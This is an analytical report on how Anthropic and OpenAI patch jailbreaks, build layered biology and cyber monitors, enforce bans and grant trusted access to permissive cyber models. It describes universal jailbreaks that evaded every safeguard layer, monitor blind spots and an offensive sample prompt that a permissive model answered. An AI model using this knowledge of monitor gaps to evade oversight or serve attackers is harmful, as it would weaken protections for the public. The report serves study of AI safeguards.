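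Peng and colleagues also tried filters that search for telltale patterns of text. These worked well against attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effect against altered versions. A patch can therefore do very well in a test on the reported jailbreak and still fail once an attacker changes the jailbreak slightly. Anthropic's figure of more than 99 per cent for the Fable 5 patch covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

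Anthropic repeated the experiment with about 16,000 prompts from its own private red-teaming exercise. It split them into an earlier and a later half, trained a classifier on generated variants of the earlier attacks, and tested the classifier on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent.

Splitting the prompts by date made the test more realistic because the classifier faced attacks that came after the ones it had learned from. However, the later attackers were trying to beat the old system and could not probe the retrained classifier and adapt, as a real attacker would after a patch. The test is good evidence that retraining stops attacks already in circulation, but weaker evidence about what attackers would try next. Anthropic expects some future methods to get around this kind of retraining entirely.

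The retrained classifier also raised more false alarms, with the rate on a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology to the training data. Without such a correction, five patches that each added 3.6 percentage points would double the original rate. Peng and colleagues adjusted their classifier's threshold to keep refusals near their original level. This protects ordinary users from extra refusals, but it may let through some attacks that a stricter setting would stop.

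Anthropic has tightened its safeguards faster than it has loosened them. It deployed the June patch to Fable 5 within three weeks of the export controls, although the patch flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Its update to reduce false alarms in biology came on 7 August, almost two months after the launch. This order makes sense if a missed attack could do far more harm than a mistaken refusal, but legitimate users have harmless requests flagged while they wait for a fix.

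### Time to patch

In its 2025 tests, Anthropic created a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes. Evaluating it took another one to two hours, and deploying it could take days. An attacker can use the jailbreak from the time it first works, before this process begins, until the fix reaches every product.

If a jailbreak circulates for five days before the developer hears of it, and the rollout takes two days, an attacker can use it for just over a week. Building the classifier takes less than 0.5 per cent of that time, so faster training would make almost no difference, whereas hearing about the jailbreak a day sooner would shorten the period by about 14 per cent. A published time to patch is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the start and end points.

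According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Combined with an attack on the AI, the flaws could have let an outsider control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, the fastest fix it has described. They were partly conventional software flaws, which engineers can often fix by correcting the code. A jailbreak may have no single fault to correct, because it exploits what the model has learned.

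Work on OpenAI's biological safeguards that summer was slower and more repetitive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, and its staff met with OpenAI's about once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. The Institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

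The export controls in the Fable 5 case lasted 18 days. That period included the government's review, so it does not measure how quickly Anthropic built or deployed the patch.

Even a fast patch stops an attacker only if they still need the model when the patch is released. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response may be inadequate on its own where a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage. Rapid response is better suited to cases in which an attacker needs help over a long period and each answer does little harm by itself, as with the novice in Anthropic's biological threat model. It suits cyber misuse less well, because someone who obtains a working exploit in one afternoon can still use it after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. The software's maintainers also have to fix the vulnerability, and the AI developer does not control how quickly they do so.

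### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. The Institute's experts needed six hours to develop it, according to OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026).

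OpenAI then made "several updates" to its safeguards but did not specify them. The Institute could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from other outside red-teaming campaigns, but it did not say the same of the Institute's jailbreak. The public evidence therefore does not show that the updates fixed the weakness.

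OpenAI still released the model, after its internal Safety Advisory Group found that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In NIST's terms, OpenAI tried to mitigate the risk with the updates and accepted the risk that they had not worked. It could have avoided that second risk temporarily by delaying the release until the Institute had tested a correctly configured version.

OpenAI disclosed more about the next model family, GPT-5.6, in July 2026. Over several rounds of testing and repair with OpenAI, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations and see the classifiers' verdicts immediately. An ordinary attacker would have neither advantage and would probably need longer. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and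 mitigate the jailbreaks the Institute had reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards active, the jailbroken model completed 10 per cent of the tasks. After further mitigations it completed none, though this result covers only one jailbreak and one set of tasks.

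OpenAI also ran the jailbreak with blocking turned off to measure how much it impaired GPT-5.6. The model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. Anthropic's case for Opus 4 had relied partly on jailbreaks making answers worse, but this one barely affected GPT-5.6's performance. A developer therefore can't count on a jailbreak weakening the model enough to protect people while it prepares a patch.

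Old jailbreaks can start working again if a change to the model or classifiers undoes an earlier fix. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its previous testing to make sure the safeguards still covered them.

### Patching under the Manage function

Four outcomes of NIST's Manage function cover most of this work.

| NIST outcome | Matching work at Anthropic and OpenAI | Main weakness |
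|---|---|---|
| Manage 2.3: respond to previously unknown risks | Triage, retraining and round-the-clock response | Speed is usually an expectation rather than a deadline |
| Manage 4.1: monitor after deployment | Bug bounties, threat intelligence and continued red-teaming | A secret jailbreak may escape all of them |
| Manage 4.2: build measurable improvements into updates | Comparing attack success and false alarms before and after a patch | Tests on old attacks say little about new ones |
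| Manage 4.3: communicate and track incidents | System cards and reports to governments | Customers and the public often cannot tell whether a fix worked |

Manage 4.3 is the hardest of the four to satisfy publicly, because a full account of an unpatched jailbreak would help attackers use it. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. This gives the details to people who can check them, but it does not inform the affected communities that NIST also mentions. A developer could publish the date of each serious report, its severity, the date of the fix and whether an outside tester had confirmed the fix, all without describing the jailbreak method.

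Patching is harder to reconcile with Manage 1.4, under which a developer documents its residual risk. The wording suggests a stable record, but a hosted model's residual risk rises when someone finds a jailbreak and falls when the developer fixes it. Suppose the risk before safeguards is 100 units of expected harm a year, and a classifier removes 95 per cent of it on ordinary days but only 20 per cent on days when a working jailbreak is available. A record based on ordinary days would put the residual risk at 5 units a year. If jailbreaks are available on 36 days of the year, the true figure is about 12.

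Patching jailbreaks faster can reduce risk more than improving the classifier. Halving the number of days with a working jailbreak, from 36 to 18, would lower the residual risk to about 9 units, compared with about 10 if the classifier's failure rate on ordinary days were halved from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

The risk can also change without any change to the model. A private jailbreak becomes more dangerous once somebody posts it online, and less dangerous once other tools offer the same help. Anthropic illustrates the second case with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw would have received a higher rating then, but would now receive the lowest because every vulnerability scanner can detect Log4Shell.

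A developer could still satisfy Manage 1.4 by keeping a dated record of residual risk and updating it after each serious jailbreak or patch. The record could give a range for the risk instead of a single figure, and state in advance how long a jailbreak may remain open before executives must reconsider the release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 works as one entry in such a record, since it discloses both the jailbreak and the failure to verify the fix. A later entry would need to give the date an outside tester confirmed that the fix worked, or state that nobody had.

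## OpenAI's safeguards for High biological capability

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, run code and complete long tasks for its user. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its models had been getting steadily closer to being able to do so.

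OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company had rewritten in April, governs this decision. It requires OpenAI to reduce the risk "sufficiently" before release, and the company's own leadership decides when it has done so.

### The High threshold

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a secondary list for further research, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without access to classified information.

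A model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with 2021 tools. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework defines its second CBRN tier the same way. OpenAI's concern at this threshold is that terrorist attacks with known agents would become more likely and more frequent. In NIST's terms, the concern is mainly the probability of an attack rather than the size of each one. The higher threshold, Critical, covers new kinds of threat and requires safeguards during development too.

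To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates possible High capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capability because users may later find better ways to draw it out.

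If the model has High capability, OpenAI must secure its weights and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. Under the previous version of the framework, OpenAI planned to check safeguards by repeating the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every plainly worded question would pass such a test, even if a simple jailbreak could get past its refusals. Under the new version, OpenAI lists the plausible ways the harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve.

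### Three claims about misuse

To argue that it has dealt with a route to severe harm, OpenAI can make one or more of three claims. Appendix C.1 of the framework gives examples of safeguards and tests for each claim.

| Claim | Example safeguards | Example tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Robustness:** malicious users cannot get the dangerous help | Refusal training, removing dangerous knowledge, resistance to jailbreaks | Red-teaming, jailbreak bounties, how common jailbreaks were in earlier releases |
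| **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI stops or catches them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Automated monitors, blocking, human investigation, bans, contact with the police | Recall and precision of the monitors, staff response times, time to patch, attempts to open new accounts unnoticed |
| **Trust-based access:** the people with access will not misuse it | Identity checks, established customer relationships, limits that vary by user | Widening access in stages and watching for abuse |

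For every plausible known route, OpenAI needs at least one of these claims to hold. It has to rely on robustness or monitoring when the user is a stranger with a new account, but relies much more on trust when the user is a vaccine laboratory given looser safeguards.

Some of the tests provide stronger evidence than others. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a record of few jailbreaks in earlier releases is weak evidence that safeguards will withstand a skilled team that attacks the new model repeatedly. Such a record would be more useful for assessing safeguards against a harm that becomes severe only when many groups attempt it.

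Staged access has a similar weakness if dangerous users are rare. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and OpenAI first gives access to 1,000 people, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them is malicious. OpenAI would therefore learn very little about the next million users from a month without abuse.

The monitoring claim depends on OpenAI catching the user within "an acceptable time frame", which the framework does not specify. A ban, like a patch, works only if the attacker still needs the model when OpenAI applies it.

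### Who accepts the residual risk

OpenAI's staff put the evidence into a Safeguards Report, which the framework introduced alongside a similar report on capabilities. The Safeguards Report matches each route to harm with its safeguards, presents evidence of how well they work, assesses the residual risk and notes any limitations. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release.

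OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership's duties include "accepting any residual risks". It also appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

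This arrangement meets some of NIST's expectations better than Anthropic's policy does. The advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, which matches the ISO definition of residual risk, and OpenAI's framework names the office that accepts that risk. But "sufficiently minimize" does not define the risk tolerance that a developer needs for Measure 2.6. Manage 1.4 is also meant to inform customers and users, who receive only a public summary that OpenAI may redact.

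Board oversight is also weaker than board approval, because the board does not have to approve a release in advance. If it reversed a release a week later, OpenAI could withdraw the model but not the answers people had already received. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), which separates the framework's requirements from its requests, classifies the board committee's role in holding the chief executive accountable as a request.

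### ChatGPT agent

The evidence that ChatGPT agent had High capability was mixed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Other experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes. They also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced user by months, and thought an inexperienced user would still need practical laboratory skills.

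OpenAI worked with outside specialists on a threat model covering novices who want to make a known biological threat and experts who want help to make or modify one. Helping experts with known threats falls outside the High threshold, but OpenAI prepared for it too. The specialists traced the steps from acquisition to deployment for a respiratory virus. They concluded, much as Anthropic had, that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months.

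OpenAI used this work to define three categories of content. "Biological weaponization" covers help with no likely legitimate use, such as help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with growing or modifying an agent, which a vaccine researcher might also need. "Low risk dual use" covers general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the first category, give no detailed practical help in the second, and answer questions in the third.

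Two monitors back up this training. A fast classifier determines whether a passage is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. The monitors check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer, across all of the product's traffic. Running the reasoning model only on passages flagged as biology reduces computation, but it means that model never checks biology content the classifier misses.

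OpenAI published results for each layer. Recall is the share of relevant items that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe answers |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers |
| Biology classifier | Examples representing real traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
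| Reasoning monitor | Difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

If the two monitors' errors were independent, together they would catch about 80 per cent of harmful content (0.96 × 0.838). The model answered about 12 per cent of the red-teamers' prompts unsafely, so roughly 2.4 per cent of those prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. This rough estimate is too high for careless attackers, because the test material was harder than ordinary misuse. It would be far too low for a skilled attacker if one disguise fooled the model and both monitors, which might be possible.

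### What the red-teamers found

Outside testers found ways around the safeguards. Sixteen experienced red-teamers with relevant PhDs sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI patched the weaknesses or, after review, decided that its policy allowed the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitors' private reasoning, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven, but the Institute had not yet tested the updated system when the card came out.

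FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three attacks that got past some but not all of its layers of safeguards. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

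A separate test measured what novices could learn with the safeguards in place. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. They could use ordinary search tools on both quizzes and ChatGPT agent on only one.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
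| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI tested for a benefit of more than 0.6 standard deviations, a threshold it had set in advance, and found no sign of one. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so the reverse test, for a benefit smaller than 0.6, would have given about 0.05 and 0.01. This is clear evidence against a benefit above the threshold, not just a failure to detect one in a small study. A smaller benefit remains possible, especially for abrin.

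OpenAI overstated what this result shows. It cited the quizzes as evidence that users could not gradually assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking questions over many sessions. But participants had one hour per quiz, whereas the attacker in OpenAI's threat model has weeks or months. The quizzes also covered abrin and anthrax, neither of which spreads easily from person to person, and not the respiratory virus at the centre of that model.

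### Why most flags are false

A monitor's precision depends on how common harmful conversations are. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on a set of difficult cases, in which harmful content was far more common than in ordinary traffic. It would have much lower precision when searching everyone's conversations for a handful of attackers.

Let *π* be the share of conversations that are malicious, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags. Its precision is then

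*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

In a hypothetical month, a company handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its first monitor has 90 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. A second monitor checks the conversations the first one flags, with 90 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Stage | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
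|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Second monitor | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |

The first monitor correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless conversations, but more than 99.9 per cent of its flags are false. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take nearly 17,000 hours every month. The second monitor cuts this to about 180 hours, which a small team could manage. This is a good reason to build monitors in stages, as OpenAI does.

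The second monitor also clears nine of the malicious conversations that the first one flagged, so the company now misses 19 in 100. The calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. If both wrongly flag the same virology questions as an attack, far more than 1,000 false flags will remain.

Even after two checks, about 12 in every 13 flags are false. Blocking an answer because of a flag would inconvenience a harmless user, but banning the user would be much worse, and reporting them to the police worse still. The company therefore needs more evidence before it takes more serious action.

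### From flags to bans and police reports

Counting flags across an account, instead of looking at single conversations, provides some of that evidence. If an attacker in the example has ten conversations, each with an 81 per cent chance of being flagged, at least three will almost certainly be flagged. If a virologist's ordinary work is falsely flagged in 1 per cent of conversations, the virologist has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag in 100 conversations, but only an 8 per cent chance of three or more. Sending accounts to human review after three flags would therefore catch nearly all such attackers and spare most such virologists.

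Real conversations are less independent than this. A virologist who studies a dangerous pathogen may ask similar questions every day, and an attacker with a good jailbreak may produce no flags. Account enforcement works best against people who are still looking for a jailbreak, because their failed attempts produce flags.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used automated systems and reviewers with expertise in biological threats to find and ban people who were trying to create a weapon. It also took measures against banned users who returned under other accounts. OpenAI said it might notify the police in extreme cases, but didn't specify what would count as one. Unlike a ban, a police report can help after someone has dangerous instructions, because investigators can look for materials and equipment.

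To test the process, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through it. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. This shows the parts of the system work together, but red-teamers who ask about weapons all day are unusually easy to spot. OpenAI published no figures on how long the reviews took or how many ordinary users it banned by mistake. It also reported no attempt by testers to return after a ban, although the framework lists undetected account creation among its example tests.

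### GPT-5 and the problem of other companies' users

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. It was the first model with safeguards for High biological capability that OpenAI offered through its API, where the company may not know whether a dangerous question comes from a developer or one of the developer's customers.

OpenAI introduced a "safety identifier", a label that a developer can attach to each end user's requests. OpenAI can hold back answers to a suspicious user until the monitor has checked them, or reject that person's future requests, without cutting off the developer. The identifier was optional at first, but after repeated harmful requests OpenAI would recommend it and might revoke access from a developer who declined. OpenAI also screened the traffic of business customers whose conversations it had agreed not to store.

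OpenAI did not retest the two monitors because they were the same as in ChatGPT agent, and it republished the July figures. But a monitor's recall depends partly on the text it classifies. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers in some cases where earlier models would have refused, and these answers may be harder to classify.

New red-teaming partly filled the gap:

- Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the programming interface and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked that information.
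- Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks. OpenAI examined 60 of them and found that the monitor would have stopped 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors.
- FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found one possible way past the monitoring system, though it made the answers much worse.
- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer.

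OpenAI was still patching the Institute's jailbreak when it published the system card. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would trigger many flags and eventually be banned. This argument is good for the person who develops the jailbreak but weaker for the next person to use it, who does not have to repeat the failed attempts. OpenAI therefore accepted a known weakness, at least for a time, and relied on few people discovering it before the patch.

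### The system in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since applied High biological safeguards more widely. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model to receive them. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also has them, while its cybersecurity capability reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI still describes the High rating as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the indicative score on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. Astra passed one of the three only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63 per cent to 90 per cent, above the 80 per cent mark. To be cautious, OpenAI assumed that the model knew the answers it withheld. Results from laboratory studies could still change the rating.

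OpenAI has kept the two-stage design and added to it. For some higher-risk uses, it now runs "activation classifiers", which read the model's internal computations much as Anthropic's probe does. If they find a warning pattern, the answer pauses on the user's screen until a second check clears or blocks it. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that a single attack is less likely to defeat both. For accounts that seem risky, it can switch the model to a stricter setting that covers more dual-use questions.

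| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe answers to severe biology prompts, model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe answers to dual-use prompts, model alone | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless prompts not wrongly refused, model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: refusals of requests it thought the model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

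Astra is clearly safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both organisations' tests. OpenAI ran its own tests on the model without its monitors, so the improvement on those tests reflects better training. The reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

SecureBio's results are much worse, with Astra answering about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse. This may be partly because the two organisations disagree about which requests Astra should refuse. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers the model gave when it did not refuse could vary substantially in risk. SecureBio also found a larger effect on legitimate users, with the share of harmless test requests that Astra refused rising from 1 to 4.7 per cent.

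Astra also resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Without its monitors, it refused 98.2 per cent of the severe biological requests in a fixed set of attacks, compared with 10.3 per cent for Sol. The gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had generated the attacks to defeat its earlier models. But half of the attacks came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the model had learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks.

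Enforcement has become more gradual. Before banning a user, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or suggest applying for trusted access. Vetted life-science organisations can get detailed dual-use help through Trusted Access for Biology Research, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is a "coarse tool" when the same knowledge has good and bad uses.

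OpenAI was also clearer about who had made the decision. In the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 cards, it said that the Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient. For Astra, it reported that the group had made a recommendation and that OpenAI's leadership, which accepts residual risk under the framework, had made the determination.

### Is the standard too vague to bind?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in practice. Stein-Perlman thought the framework's new structure was more sensible and considered robustness a valid way to prevent misuse. But he called the High standard "super vague" because the framework did not establish how confident OpenAI had to be. Sufficiently minimizing a risk would be enough for any dangerous capability, however great, so the phrase does not distinguish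 a strict standard from a lax one.

He raised a similar problem with the threshold itself. A model might enable one novice in 10,000 to create a biological threat, or nearly all of them, and the definition does not specify which counts as High. OpenAI has avoided the worst consequence of this ambiguity by applying the safeguards before it is sure a model needs them. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the High classification of ChatGPT agent a "significant step".

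The system cards partly address the objection. They describe the layers, give error rates, report successful attacks by outsiders, and list the remaining risks with OpenAI's reasons for accepting them. A critic can use this information to challenge a particular argument, such as the one based on the one-hour quizzes. The cards give much less indication of what result would have stopped a release. The reasoning monitor had 83.8 per cent recall on difficult examples, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have delayed ChatGPT agent if the figure had been 70 per cent.

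Security is even harder to check from outside. Stein-Perlman argued in *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on that release, that a claim to meet the High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Misuse safeguards are easier to examine because anyone with an account can attack them, although OpenAI's rules forbid bypassing them without permission.

Under the framework, High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, so the critics who analysed its wording went too far in concluding that it guarantees no mitigation at all. Their conclusion was closer to the truth about enforcement, because in April 2025 OpenAI's leadership could interpret the rule and no outside body had the job of checking. California's law has since changed this a little by requiring OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, which contains the same "sufficiently minimize" test.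 The state could check whether OpenAI had written down its justification, but would struggle to prove that the remaining risk was too large.

OpenAI could remove much of the vagueness without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Its framework already requires staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. For ChatGPT agent, it published two of these thresholds, at least 95 per cent recall for the biology classifier and a limit of 0.6 standard deviations in the novice quizzes. It could also publish thresholds for the reasoning monitor's recall, the time staff take to review a dangerous account and the amount of red-teaming a system must withstand. If OpenAI published them before testing began, outsiders could see when a safeguard had missed its target and ask why leadership had accepted the result.

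## Trusted access to models with strong cyber capability

Few people need practical help with growing a dangerous pathogen, so a biology classifier can block it without hindering many users. In cybersecurity, however, security teams need help every day with finding and exploiting software flaws so that they can fix them before criminals use them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore weigh the user's identity heavily when deciding what help to allow. Unvetted users get a restricted model, while vetted security teams get fewer refusals or access to a model that the public can't use.

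### Why identity matters more than wording

Defenders and attackers make much the same requests. NIST raised this problem in its misuse draft, and it also led OpenAI to vet users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Vetting can help because it adds information that the request doesn't contain.

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a model for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is malicious, and the malicious ones are twice as likely to trigger a classifier. About one in 500 of the people flagged is then an attacker, so blocking everyone flagged would turn away roughly 500 defenders for each attacker. If a vetting process admits 90 per cent of defenders and 5 per cent of attackers, only about one in 18,000 of the people admitted is malicious. Vetting changes the odds by a factor of 18, compared with 2 for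 the classifier. These numbers are invented, and a patient criminal might pass vetting more than 5 per cent of the time, but no plausible classifier could do as well as vetting when attackers and defenders use the same words.

The dispute that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 involved the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak that worried the government, as the company understood it, consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The government saw a way around the safeguards, while Anthropic replied that defenders use this level of capability every day. Both descriptions could be accurate, because finding a flaw is a step in both repairing and exploiting it.

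### OpenAI's programme from February to April 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cyber capability. It had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login credentials, and used classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. OpenAI expected both measures to interrupt some legitimate work. Individuals could reduce the interruptions by passing an automated identity check, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. The programme still required everyone in it to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and it prohibited stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

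An identity check confirms who a user is but doesn't reveal what they intend to do. It works mainly as a deterrent, because the company can give the police the name of a verified user who attacks a hospital, for example. This deters a security consultant who could lose their career much more than a criminal in a country that won't extradite them.

On 14 April, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, and offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also reverse-engineer compiled software, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts do this to study malware, and attackers do it to look for flaws in commercial products. OpenAI first released the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. *Trusted access for the next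 era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the expansion of the whole programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI judged its existing safeguards sufficient for a broad release of its current general models, but thought that models trained to be more permissive needed a narrower release. It also warned that it might limit use of the permissive models under "zero data retention", where it keeps no record of a customer's conversations, and on other companies' platforms, where it may not see who is asking or why. Once a company has loosened a model's refusals for a customer, monitoring is one of the few protections left, so it makes sense to refuse customers who want both the permissive model and complete privacy.

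### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider suite of security products and access, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models that summer. On 10 August, OpenAI split trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI has since updated the list of models, and by late 2026 the tiers worked as follows.

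| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies, governments | Approved organisations only |
| Main uses | Code review, threat modelling, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorised attack testing, controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
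| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | None | None | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | None | None | Needs a separate approval |

Users need more vetting for more capable models. A Blue user gets looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol, and even Red approval does not give access to GPT-6 Cyber.

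The two tiers differ far more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model did what the user asked in a test OpenAI built from requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with all safeguards on and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model but not its trained refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 per cent, and researchers had complained about the refusals.

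Nearly all the protection against these requests came from the model's own training, and Red removes most of that protection. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome. It doesn't mention a client, a test or permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, and the other models refused. For Red users, OpenAI largely gives up robustness, one of the three claims it can make under its Preparedness Framework, and relies on the other two, monitoring and trust.

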